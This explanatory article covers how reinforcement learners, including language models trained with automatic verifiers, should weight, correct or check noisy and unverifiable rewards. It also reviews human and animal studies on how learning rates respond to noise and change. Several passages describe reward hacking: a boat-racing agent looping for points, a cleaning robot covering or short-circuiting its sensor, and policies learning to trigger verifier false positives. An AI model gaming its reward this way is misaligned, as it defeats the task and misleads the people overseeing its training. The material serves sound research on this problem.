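# How a learning agent should weight rewards it cannot verify

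## What does it mean for a reward to be noisy or unverifiable?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns what to do by acting and receiving a numerical score, called the reward. Nobody shows the program the right action, so it has to try actions, find out which bring more reward, and take those more often. Engineers use it to control robots, play games and, more recently, train large language models to reason.

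Learning from rewards depends on the rewards being right, and often they aren't. A sensor can misread, a grading program can have a bug, and a person giving scores can make a mistake or lie. The learner usually sees only the score, so someone has to decide how much a doubtful score should change what the learner believes and does.

### The learning loop

At each step, the learner receives a state, which describes its surroundings, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. The learner picks actions using a rule called its policy, which usually gives each action a probability. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the response is the action.

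*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of practical ways learning systems could misbehave, uses a cleaning robot as an example throughout. Suppose that such a robot vacuums and mops, and that its reward for each finished room is a cleanliness score from 0 to 10 given by a dirt sensor.

A single reward describes a single occasion. To choose well, the robot needs a value estimate, a running figure for how much reward an action brings on average. It can keep one with a simple rule:

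new estimate = old estimate + gain × (observed reward − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. If the robot expects a reward of 6 from mopping the kitchen and the sensor returns 10, the prediction error is 4. With a gain of 0.25, the estimate rises to 7.

The gain determines how much one reward counts. If the learner sets it to 1/n at the nth reward, the rule produces the ordinary average, in which every reward has the same weight. A constant gain gives more weight to recent rewards. At 0.25, the latest reward makes up 25% of the estimate, the one before it about 19%, and the reward from ten steps earlier about 1.4%. This suits a changing world, but the estimate never quite settles. The Kalman gain, one classical choice, depends on the uncertainty of the estimate relative to that of the new observation.

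Actions also have later consequences, so many learners replace the reward in this rule with a learning target, which is the reward plus the estimated value of whatever comes next. A false reward can therefore distort other estimates. If the sensor gives the kitchen too high a reward, the robot's estimate for the corridor leading to the kitchen goes up too.

### Learning a policy directly

Language models have far too many possible responses for a table of estimates. Their trainers adjust the policy itself, with a method called the policy gradient. In its basic form, each sampled action changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, as follows:

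change in θ = α × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move θ to make that action more probable. The step size α plays the same role as the gain in updating an estimate. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The baseline moves with the scores, so adding 4 points to every reward has no effect on the updates once the baseline has adjusted.

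Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gets its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. It is a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic verifier, such as a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, scores each response. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage means that the response beat the group's average. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact value depends on how one computes the standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation (dividing by four) is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Now suppose the verifier wrongly accepts the second response.

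| Response | Correct? | Right score | Advantage | Score with one error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | no | 0 | −1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | no | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 4 | yes | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |

One wrong score changes all four updates. Training now encourages the second response as much as the two correct ones, which it encourages less than before. If the verifier also accepted the third response, all four scores would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

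### The reward the designer meant and the reward the learner gets

In the textbook account, the reward defines the task, so it cannot be false. To describe errors, we need to distinguish the true reward, r*, which the designer intends, from the observed reward, r̃, which the learner receives. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, presents a formal model in which the observed reward can differ from the true one in some states and match it in others. In one of its examples, a program trained on a boat-racing game found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same targets. This gave it a high score, which was its observed reward, but it lost every race and its true reward was zero.

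The reward a learner receives can differ from the true reward even when nothing has malfunctioned. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 2 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together. A simplified reward gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other two rooms, so a robot that maximizes it picks the attic, the worse option. The reward is calculated as the designer specified, but the specification is wrong. From the rewards alone, the learner could not distinguish this mistake from a sensor that fails to detect cleaning in the bedroom and kitchen.

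Deciding what the true reward is can require judgment. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a success if the designer wants only right answers, but a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

### What makes a reward unverifiable

A reward is unverifiable for a learner that has no second source to check it against. The cleaning robot has only one dirt sensor, and if that sensor can't detect grey dust, a second reading will miss it too. Everitt and colleagues trace the problem to the standard set-up, in which a learner finds out about the reward in a state only by being in that state. They imagine a house robot that steps into the shower, short-circuits its reward sensor and receives the maximum score. Nothing the robot observes in other states can show whether that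 score is real.

Whether a reward is noisy is separate from whether it can be verified. A cheap sensor's readings may scatter widely and still be easy to check if a person walks through the house every evening, while even a perfectly accurate sensor is unverifiable if nobody ever checks the house.

Whether a reward is verifiable also depends on who is checking it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added errors to the verifier. Because the researchers could compute the right answers, they could follow the true reward throughout training, while the models received only the faulty one. Outside such experiments, a perfect verifier is often too expensive or impossible to build.

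In RLVR, a reward is called "verifiable" when a program can check the response, even if the model has no way to check that program. The program can make mistakes. For example, one that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" because its answer key has "1/2".

### How a dirt sensor can go wrong

The mildest fault is random error with zero mean, which cancels out in the long run. For example, a sensor might score a room that deserves a 6 as 5.2, then 6.9, then 6.1. The size of the error may depend only on how clean the room is, so the agent can't get more favorable errors by cleaning in a different way. If the errors are independent, averaging a hundred readings cuts the typical error to a tenth.

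Random error can also be biased. Suppose the sensor scatters as before but reads 2 points too high on average. The average of a thousand readings will then be precise but about 2 points too high. If the bias is the same in every room, it won't change the ranking of rooms or affect a learner that compares scores with a baseline. Yes-or-no rewards are biased whenever they are noisy, because an error can only lower a clean room's score or raise a dirty room's. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports training language models with a verifier deliberately made to accept 10% of wrong responses and reject 20% of right ones. A dirt sensor with those error rates would give dirty rooms an average score of 0.1 and clean rooms 0.8, so clean rooms would still score higher, but by 0.7 instead of 1.

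An error is systematic when it depends on the situation or on some property of what the learner did. For example, the sensor might mistake a rug's flecks for crumbs and score that room too low every time, however well the robot has vacuumed it. Egashira and colleagues distinguish random from systematic error in this way. They note that the rates of a random error stay fixed during training, while those of a systematic error can change because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid the error. If the robot can choose its rooms, it may stop visiting the one with the rug, and the measured error rate will fall even though nobody has repaired the sensor.

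Some systematic errors are exploitable, meaning that they are false positives the policy can learn to produce. If the sensor gives full marks whenever it detects no dirt, the robot can earn a 10 by covering the sensor. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot closing its eyes, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists one that triggers a sensor without completing the task. A robot doesn't have to intend to cheat to learn this. If it covers the sensor once by accident and the score beats the baseline, the update makes covering the sensor more likely. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as well as the sensor. Gupta and Joshi reserve the term for cases where the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, a blind spot under the bed is harmless while the robot has only a vacuum, but becomes exploitable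 when someone fits it with a broom, because the robot can then sweep dirt there.

In a deliberate misreport, another party picks the false value. The tenant might enter the score by hand and press 10 so that the robot will leave her alone, or an intruder might alter the signal on its way from the sensor. Unlike a worn sensor, a person can adapt to the learner's defences. If the robot starts to ignore every score above 9, the tenant can enter 8.9.

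Sometimes there is no reading at all, as when the sensor's battery dies and the robot finishes the room without a score. Everitt and colleagues give this case its own blank symbol, separate from every number. The distinction matters because a robot that records a blank as a 0 will learn that it cleaned the room badly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes learners that see their reward on only a small fraction of occasions, although their performance on all of them counts. Such a learner can ignore the unscored occasions, but it will then usually learn very slowly.

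### Weighting, correcting and checking

The right response to a doubtful reward depends on which of these faults makes it doubtful. People easily confuse the three responses because all of them amount to "trusting the reward less".

Weighting means letting the observation count for less, usually through a smaller gain. Say the robot's estimate for a room is 6 and the sensor returns a 10. A gain of 0.5 moves the estimate to 8, and a gain of 0.1 moves it to 6.4. If the sensor keeps returning 10, both estimates approach 10, but covering half the distance takes one reading with a gain of 0.5 and about seven with a gain of 0.1.

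Weighting can also have no effect, depending on where in the calculation it happens. Halving all four scores in the GRPO example halves both their distances from the mean and the standard deviation that those distances are divided by, so the advantages stay at +1, −1, −1 and +1. A discount applied equally to the whole group has an effect only if it comes after that division.

Correcting an observation means changing its value but not its weight. If the robot's owner knows that the sensor reads 2 points too high, a 10 becomes an 8. For yes-or-no rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* gives a formula that subtracts the false positive rate from the observed reward, then divides the result by one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. If those rates are 10% and 20%, a "clean" verdict becomes (1 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about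 1.29, and a "dirty" verdict becomes (0 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about −0.14. The individual scores look odd, but they average exactly 1 over clean rooms and 0 over dirty ones. The formula requires knowing the error rates, which the sensor can't supply.

Checking means getting better evidence, whereas weighting and correcting only rework readings the robot already has. The robot's owner could install a second sensor of a different make, or inspect some of the rooms in person. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contrasts a quick signal, whether any dirt is visible on the floor, with the verdict of a user who has spent a few hours looking closely at the result. Since nobody can spend hours on every room, the paper suggests combining a few careful evaluations with frequent use of the quick signal. Checking can also make the other responses possible. An owner who inspects fifty dirty rooms and finds that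 the sensor passed five of them can estimate the false positive rate and use it to correct the scores of uninspected rooms, as long as the sensor makes mistakes at the same rate there.

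## How far should one uncertain reward move the learner's estimate?

The gains in the examples so far, such as 0.5 and 0.1, were arbitrary. A learner can calculate the best gain, given how noisy an observation is and how uncertain its estimate was beforehand.

### The Kalman gain

Suppose that the cleaning robot's score now runs from 0 to 1, and that the robot has an estimate, m, of the true reward for mopping the kitchen. Let P be the variance of that estimate, meaning the average squared distance between it and the true reward. The sensor then returns an observed reward, y, which is the true reward plus random noise with mean zero and variance λ. With a gain of a, the robot's usual update is:

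new estimate = m + a(y − m)

The new estimate keeps a share 1 − a of the old error and takes in a share a of the noise. If the two are independent, their squares add up:

expected squared error = (1 − a)²P + a²λ

A larger gain removes more of the old error but lets in more noise. To find the best compromise, set the derivative with respect to a to zero. This gives −2(1 − a)P + 2aλ = 0, and solving for a gives the Kalman gain:

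K = P / (P + λ)

The update reduces the estimate's variance to (1 − K)P. In *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation*, Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2026) prove that no other gain gives a smaller expected squared error, whatever the noise distribution. If the estimate's error and the noise are both Gaussian, Bayes' rule gives exactly the same new estimate.

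Say the robot's estimate is 0.5, with a variance of 0.04, and the sensor returns 1.0. How far the estimate should move depends on the sensor:

| | Good sensor (λ = 0.04) | Poor sensor (λ = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| New estimate | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Variance after the update | 0.02 | 0.036 |

Trusting a noisy reward too much can be worse than ignoring it. If the robot used a gain of 0.5 with the poor sensor, its expected squared error would rise from 0.04 to 0.10. The break-even point is twice the Kalman gain, so here any gain above 0.2 increases the expected error. Too small a gain wastes information but never increases the expected error.

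The gain depends on the two variances, not on the observed reward, so the formula doesn't give less weight to an extreme value that may be wrong. A surprising reward moves the estimate further because its prediction error is larger.

### Repeated readings

Each update makes the estimate more certain, so the next reading gets a smaller gain. The arithmetic is simplest in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. Each reading adds 1/λ to the precision of the estimate, and from this Bloor and colleagues derive the gain for the nth reading of the same quantity:

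gain for reading n = 1 / (n + λ/P)

Here P is the variance before the first reading. With the good sensor, the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. With the poor sensor, they are 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, because the robot's starting estimate counts for as much as nine readings. If the robot started with no idea of the true reward, P would be very large, λ/P would be close to zero, and the gains would be close to 1, 1/2, 1/3, as in an ordinary average.

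When some readings are noisier than others, the same updates produce a weighted average in which each reading's weight is one divided by its noise variance. This is inverse-variance weighting:

estimate = (m/P + y₁/λ₁ + y₂/λ₂ + …) / (1/P + 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + …)

Suppose the good sensor returns 1.0 and the poor one returns 0.2. The starting estimate and the good reading each have a weight of 25, and the poor reading has about 2.8, so the final estimate is about 0.72, regardless of the order of the readings. Nine readings from the poor sensor weigh as much as one from the good sensor, so a robot with only a poor sensor can still reach an accurate estimate with enough readings, as long as the errors are independent and average zero.

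The gain shrinks towards zero only because the formula treats the true reward as constant. If the true reward can drift, the robot has to add some variance back to P between readings.

### Learning targets as noisy measurements

A learning target can be wrong even if the reward is exactly right, because the target also includes the estimated value of whatever comes next. Bloor and colleagues propose Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning (HGPQ), which treats every learning target as a noisy measurement of the value it is meant to match and applies the Kalman gain to it. They designed it for self-driving laboratories, where automated equipment runs chemical or biological experiments and an algorithm chooses the next settings. A laboratory may be able to run only tens or hundreds of experiments, so it can't spare any to find a good gain by trial and error.

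HGPQ keeps its value estimates in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every combination of state and action an estimate and a variance. The model assumes that similar combinations have similar values, so one target also changes the estimates around it. To update a neighboring combination, HGPQ replaces the P on top of the fraction with the covariance, which measures how closely the neighbor's value varies with the value being updated directly. Suppose P and λ are both 0.04 for the kitchen, and its covariance with the pantry is 0.03. A prediction error of 0.5 in the kitchen then raises the kitchen's estimate by 0.25 and the pantry's by about 0.19, although the robot has never cleaned the pantry.

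Bloor and colleagues split the error of a learning target into three parts:

- **Reward noise** is the difference between the observed reward and the average reward for that state and action.
- **Next-state variation** arises because the same action can lead to different states, some of them worth more than others.
- **Next-estimate error** arises because the learner has to value those states with its own imperfect estimates.

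Reward noise and next-state variation are drawn afresh each time, so they average out. Next-estimate error doesn't, because targets that lead to similar states rely on nearly the same wrong estimate. HGPQ therefore leaves this error out of λ. The error remains as a bias, which should shrink as the estimates for later steps improve.

### Where the noise variance comes from

The Kalman gain is only as good as the value of λ. Bloor and colleagues recount that several earlier methods, including Gaussian process temporal differences (2003) and Kalman temporal differences (2010), used a single λ for all targets. Users of these methods had to tune λ instead of the gain.

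A single λ fits reinforcement learning badly. Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the noise in learning targets depends on the state and action even in a fully predictable environment, because the policy behind the targets keeps changing. They used noise variances to decide which actions to try, not to weight updates. In the notation used here, their measure of how much an action can teach the learner is log(1 + P/λ), which is small when the Kalman gain is small.

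Tripp and Shachter's Kalman filter Q-learning (2013) gave each target its own λ, based on how uncertain the learner was about the next state's value. Bloor and colleagues object that this treats errors in the estimate of that value as though they would average out.

A neural network can also learn the variances. Suzuki and Ogata (2021), in *Stable deep reinforcement learning method by predicting uncertainty in rewards*, added a branch to a game-playing network that predicted the variance of the reward, and divided the squared errors by it. On three Atari games with random noise added to the rewards, the network learned faster than the same network without the branch and reached about the same top score, though its results also got worse at the highest noise level. It learned faster without added noise too. Suzuki and Ogata suggest that ordinary Atari rewards already contain some uncertainty,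 but the extra branch may have helped for other reasons.

*Regularization and Variance-Weighted Regression Achieves Minimax Optimality in Linear MDPs* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest theoretical case for variance weighting. It studies problems in which values are a weighted sum of known features and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. In this analysis, weighting targets by the inverse of the variance of the next state's value reduces the number of samples needed to guarantee a good policy by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. This factor compares theoretical guarantees, not measured performance.

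Deep variance weighting, the practical version of the method, trains a second network to predict the variances. It improved two standard algorithms on almost all of the simplified Atari games tested. A separate test on 300 random problems varied the number of samples used for each variance estimate. The weighted method beat the unweighted one with 100,000 samples, but with 5,000 it did worse than it did with the true variances, so poor estimates lost part of the benefit.

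### How HGPQ estimates noise

HGPQ estimates λ by checking how well the other targets predict each one. It leaves out one target, predicts it from all the rest, and records the difference, known as the leave-one-out residual. A large residual can mean that the target is noisy, or that the model has too little data nearby to predict it well. The Gaussian process already supplies the variance of its own prediction, so HGPQ can subtract it:

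λ = expected squared residual − variance of the prediction

If the expected squared residual is 0.50 and the prediction has a variance of 0.10, λ is the difference, 0.40. HGPQ also sets a small minimum for λ to allow for noise in the reward sensor. A single residual gives a poor estimate of a variance, so a second Gaussian process smooths the squared residuals (on a logarithmic scale) over neighboring states and actions. Next-estimate error mostly cancels out of this calculation because neighboring targets share it, so the prediction contains it too.

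Bloor and colleagues first tested these estimates on two small artificial problems where they could calculate the right values. In one, actions had unpredictable results in some states and almost predictable results in others. In the predictable half, the average error of the learned values was 0.006 with HGPQ's variances, 0.011 with one fitted λ per time step, and 0.147 with only the small minimum. Using only the minimum treated every target as nearly exact, so noise from the unpredictable states spoiled the estimates in the predictable ones.

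They then compared HGPQ with eleven other methods on five simulated tasks: a chemical reactor, a culture of cyanobacteria, a pendulum, a mass on a spring, and a simple linear problem. They set 15 thresholds for how close a method came to the best result that any method found. HGPQ reached 69% of the thresholds within 150 episodes (complete runs of a task) and 77% within 300. Only one other method reached as many, and it needed 2,000 episodes. However, three simpler methods did about as well as HGPQ on the linear problem, and three methods did better than HGPQ on the reactor after 2,000 episodes.

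Those comparisons mix many differences between methods. Bloor and colleagues also ran a cleaner test that changed only λ. On four of the tasks, they replaced HGPQ's individual variances with a constant tuned for each task, and results got worse on all four. On the reactor, the final score fell from 0.059 to 0.007, on a scale where 1 is the most product attainable.

They also randomly shuffled the variances among the targets of each time step, so the learner applied the same set of weights to the wrong targets. This multiplied the final cost by 6.5 on the pendulum and by 3.2 on the mass and spring. Giving all the targets of a time step the same average variance did less harm. A learner that can't tell which of its rewards are noisy may therefore do better with equal weights than with weights based on bad guesses.

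The evidence for leaving out error in the next estimate is weaker. When Bloor and colleagues added the uncertainty of the next estimate to λ, learning was slower at first on both the pendulum and the mass and spring, but the final cost on the mass and spring improved from 0.097 to 0.069.

All five tasks are simulations, and most of the noise in them comes from the process the learner controls, such as fluctuating reaction rates. The results support weighting when learning targets are noisy, but the tasks don't test it on rewards that are misreported or systematically wrong.

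### When weighting changes only the speed

Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026) prove in *WIMLE* that a robot can give less weight to noisy rewards without undervaluing the rooms where they occur. Suppose the sensor scores the kitchen at 1.0 and then at 0.6, for an average of 0.8. If both scores have a weight of 0.1, the weighted average is still 0.8, because the weight appears on the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels. The proof covers any positive weights that depend only on the state and action. With enough data, the learner reaches the same answer under any such weights, though they affect how quickly it gets there.

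The weights must not depend on the reward itself. If the robot halved the weight of every score above 0.9, the kitchen's average would fall to about 0.73. The learner must also be flexible enough to give each state and action its own value. If the robot has to use one estimate for both the kitchen, worth 1.0, and the corridor, worth 0.2, equal weights give 0.6. Giving the kitchen a quarter of the corridor's weight lowers the estimate to 0.36. A neural network too small to fit every case has to compromise in the same way, and the weights determine which cases it fits badly.

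In a second proof, Aghabozorgi and colleagues show why weighting speeds up learning. If values are a weighted sum of features, and the target errors are independent and average zero, weighting each target by the inverse of its variance gives the least variable estimates of any unbiased method that is linear in the targets.

WIMLE applies the idea to artificial transitions, which it generates with seven models trained to predict the next state and reward. It weights each one by 1/(σ + 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the predictions, so transitions count less when the predictions vary widely. Real transitions always have a weight of 1. WIMLE's weights fall much more slowly with uncertainty than the theoretical inverse-variance weights. For standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6, inverse-variance weights differ by a factor of 9, while WIMLE's differ by a factor of 1.3.

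In a task where a simulated humanoid learns to run, removing only the weights slowed learning, and early in training it could make performance worse than using no artificial data at all. This comparison covers one task and five runs. The benefit may also go beyond speed, because when real and artificial transitions conflict for the same state and action, the weights pull the learner's final estimate towards the real data.

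### Why shrinking every reward is not a discount

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, even if the multiplier is meant to express distrust of the rewards. If mopping earns an average reward of 0.8 and vacuuming earns 0.6, halving every reward gives 0.4 and 0.3, so mopping is still better. The same holds for long sequences of actions, because halving every reward halves the total reward of every policy.

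Halving the rewards doesn't change the Kalman gain, because it divides both P and λ by four and so leaves P / (P + λ) the same. A learner with a fixed step size will take smaller steps when its rewards shrink, but reducing the step size would have the same effect. Similarly, Kitamura and colleagues note that multiplying all the weights by one number leaves the solution of the regression unchanged and amounts to a different learning rate.

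Shrinking only the doubtful rewards changes which policy the learner prefers, often for the worse. Suppose a robot's sensor is noisy in the rooms it mops, and its scores average 0.8 for mopping and 0.6 for vacuuming. If the robot halves the mopping scores, its estimate for mopping drops to 0.4 and it chooses to vacuum, even though the noisy scores were right on average. A smaller gain would have slowed its learning about mopping without pushing the estimate down.

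### When learned variances mislead

A learner that estimates its own noise variances can mistake a hard case for a noisy one, because its predictions are far from the observed values in both. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, studied networks that learn to predict a value and its variance together. The usual training method divides each prediction error by the predicted variance. Early in training, the network fits some regions badly, so it predicts a high variance there. This reduces the weight of those regions, and training then does little to improve the fit.

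Dividing each point's loss by a well-calibrated variance gives points with small errors more influence on the network than points with large ones. Under ordinary squared error, a point with an error of 1 has ten times the influence of a point with an error of 0.1. After dividing by variances equal to the squared errors, the second point has ten times the influence of the first.

Seitzer and colleagues showed the problem with a simple wave and almost no noise. After 10 million updates, the network still hadn't fitted part of the wave, while a network trained on ordinary squared error fitted all of it in about 100,000. When they tested predictions of how objects move, the network largely ignored the most important examples, those in which objects interacted.

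They weaken the weighting by multiplying each point's loss by its predicted variance raised to a power β. A β of 0 keeps the full inverse-variance weights, and a β of 1 gives every point the same weight when the network learns its predictions. They found that 0.5 generally worked best, which means dividing by the standard deviation. For two points with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6, this reduces the ratio between their weights from 9 to 3. They also stress that the right choice depends on whether the badly fitted points are noisy or merely difficult, and the size of the network's errors doesn't show which.

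These experiments involved ordinary prediction, not reinforcement learning, but Suzuki and Ogata's Atari network uses the same kind of loss. HGPQ has a milder form of the trade-off. In Bloor and colleagues' second artificial problem, the true value rose sharply at one point, and HGPQ gave the targets around the rise a high variance. Its error beyond the rise was less than a quarter of the error with a single λ, but its error in the region containing the rise was larger (0.121 compared with 0.098).

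A learner can also give its targets too much weight. This sometimes happened when Bloor and colleagues fitted a single λ together with the rest of the model. The model could pass close to every target, noise included, so the estimate of λ fell towards its minimum. On the reactor, this reduced the final return by about 25%, though with a wide margin of uncertainty.

### Errors that don't average out

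Inverse-variance weighting assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the robot's readings have independent noise with a variance of 0.36, plus an unknown offset that is the same for every reading and has a variance of 0.04. Averaging 100 readings reduces the noise variance to 0.0036 but leaves the offset variance at 0.04, for a total of about 0.044. If the robot added the two variances and treated every error as independent, it would calculate a variance of 0.40/100, or 0.004, which is about one-eleventh of the actual variance.

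A constant bias is the extreme case. Say the true reward for the kitchen is 0.5, the robot's estimate is also 0.5, and the sensor always reads 0.3 too high on top of its usual noise. If P starts at 0.04, the estimate will on average move as follows:

| Number of readings | Estimate with λ = 0.04 | Estimate with λ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
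| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A lower weight only delays the error. Only a weight of zero would prevent it, but then the robot would learn nothing from the sensor. The robot also becomes more confident as it takes more readings. After 100 readings with λ at 0.04, it calculates that its estimate is typically off by 0.02, when it is off by about 0.3. HGPQ's leave-one-out residuals wouldn't reveal the problem, because raising every reading by 0.3 raises the predictions by almost the same amount.

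Inverse-variance weighting can favor the wrong source. Suppose the good sensor, with a λ of 0.04, reads 0.3 too high, while the poor sensor, with a λ of 0.36, is right on average. If the robot takes equally many readings from both, the biased sensor gets 90% of the combined weight, and the estimate settles about 0.27 too high. The robot would do better to use only the poor sensor. With enough readings, it could notice that the two averages differ by 0.3, but it couldn't tell from that difference alone which sensor is wrong.

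## Do people and animals discount unreliable rewards?

How much a robot should learn from a surprising reward depends on what caused it. Suppose mopping the kitchen has been worth about 0.5 and the dirt sensor suddenly returns 1.0. If the reading is a fluke, the robot should mostly ignore it. But if the tenant has laid a floor that is easier to clean, the old estimate is out of date and the robot should rely mostly on the new reading. People and animals face the same problem, and psychologists have measured how they handle it.

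### Why noise and change need opposite gains

The Kalman gain needs one more term when the true reward can drift. If v is the variance of the drift between one reading and the next, the learner adds it to the uncertainty it already has:

gain = (P + v) / (P + v + λ)

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, call v the volatility and λ the stochasticity. Say the robot's estimate is 0.5, with a P of 0.02, and the sensor returns 1.0:

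| | Ordinary case | Noisy sensor | Changing kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift variance (v) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Noise variance (λ) | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Expected squared prediction error | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gain | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| New estimate | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

In the ordinary case, the update brings the variance back to 0.02, so the gain stays at 0.5 however many readings the robot takes.

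The robot can use the order of the readings to choose between a gain of 0.1 and 0.9, but not the size of the surprises, because the noisy sensor and the changing kitchen produce equally large ones. After a noisy reading of 1.0, the next one usually falls back towards 0.5, but after a real change it stays near 1.0. Piray and Daw express this as a correlation between successive rewards, which drift raises and noise lowers.

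### Learning faster when rewards keep changing

Behrens and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the Value of Information in an Uncertain World*, provided the first evidence that people raise their learning rate when rewards are changing. Psychologists infer this rate from how strongly each outcome affects a person's later choices. The task had a stable block of 120 trials and a volatile block of 170 trials in which each option's chance of giving a reward kept changing. People had higher learning rates when the changes were frequent, according to the review *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025).

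In other experiments, people also learned faster when volatility was higher. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, 20 people had an average learning rate of 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* (2017) reports that people adjust their learning rates separately for wins and losses. If only their wins are volatile, they learn faster from wins than from losses.

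The effect doesn't show up in every analysis. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) estimated a learning rate for each trial and found no difference between stable and volatile blocks, though the unequal lengths of the blocks may have hidden a difference.

Rats change their learning rates too. Across 2,630 blocks of choices in *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate*, rats learned faster in the first ten trials of a block than in the last ten, just as the Kalman gain falls over a block.

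### Mistaking noise for change

Two old findings about animal conditioning seem to contradict each other on whether unreliable outcomes speed up or slow down learning. Hall and Pearce trained rats to expect a moderate shock after a tone, then made the shock stronger. Rats that heard a few tones without a shock just before the change learned about the stronger shock much faster than rats that hadn't. In the partial reinforcement extinction effect, however, unreliable outcomes slow learning. When rewards stop, animals that were rewarded after only half of the signals take longer to stop responding than animals that were rewarded after every signal.

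Piray and Daw explain both results with a model that estimates v and λ together. It keeps about a hundred guesses at the two variances and gives more weight to those that best predict the next reward. The shocks suddenly went missing after a long run of consistent ones, so the model attributes their absence to change and raises its gain. The half-time rewards were irregular from the start, so it attributes this to noise and lowers its gain.

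A learner that can adjust only one of the two variances will change its learning rate in the wrong direction when the other one changes. Suppose the robot has the noisy sensor but assumes that λ is always 0.04. Its squared prediction errors average 0.40, and it can explain them only by raising v to 0.34. The extra noise then makes it learn faster, with a gain of 0.9 when it should use 0.1.

Piray and Daw see the opposite mistake in animals with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about rewards and threats. In one experiment, a sudden change in the link between signals and food sped up learning in healthy rats but slowed it in rats with amygdala damage. The model reproduces this result if the damaged rats can't raise v and so treat the change as noise. It also fits an experiment in which amygdala damage impaired monkeys more when a perfectly reliable reward switched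 sides than when an unreliable one did. These are simulations of existing data, and Piray and Daw acknowledge that many of the results may have other explanations.

### Noise is harder to recognize than change

Experiments like that of Behrens and colleagues can't show whether people give each reward less weight when rewards are noisier. These experiments used yes-or-no rewards, whose variance depends only on their average, so an experimenter can't add noise without changing the average.

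Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, varied noise and volatility separately. They had 70 people choose between two shapes that won and lost different amounts of money, up to £1. In volatile blocks, the average amount jumped between a low range (25p to 40p) and a high one (60p to 75p) every 9 to 15 trials. In noisy blocks, individual amounts had a standard deviation of 35p instead of 5p. The amounts were similarly spread in both kinds of block, so people had to use the order of the amounts to tell noise from volatility.

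People's learning rates rose with volatility, as they should, but didn't fall overall with noise. When volatility was low, noise even raised them. A Bayesian model given the same outcomes adjusted correctly to both volatility and noise.

Pulcu and Browning then limited the model to a few possible levels of noise and volatility, choosing the number of levels that best matched each person's choices. This coarser model often mistook noise for volatility. People did learn more slowly on the trials that it classed as noisy. Part of this agreement is expected, because the researchers had fitted the model to the same choices. Pupil size is a more independent check. The volunteers' pupils were larger when the coarse model estimated high volatility or low noise, but their size didn't differ in this way between the actual blocks.

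Fang and Piray (2026) got a different result with a much larger sample in their preprint, *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*. They asked 2,532 people to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird moved about, which made the task volatile, and wind blew the bags off course, which added noise. Learning rates rose with the bird's movement and fell with the wind, as in an earlier sample of 643 people. A group of 723 also adjusted correctly to both volatility and noise in two tasks with yes-or-no outcomes.

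Individuals varied a lot around these averages. Fang and Piray found 349 people (14%) who responded correctly to volatility but learned faster when there was more noise, and 315 (12%) who responded correctly to noise but learned more slowly when there was more volatility. Another 526 adjusted clearly in the right direction for both. More than half of the sample didn't meet the strict criteria for any of these groups.

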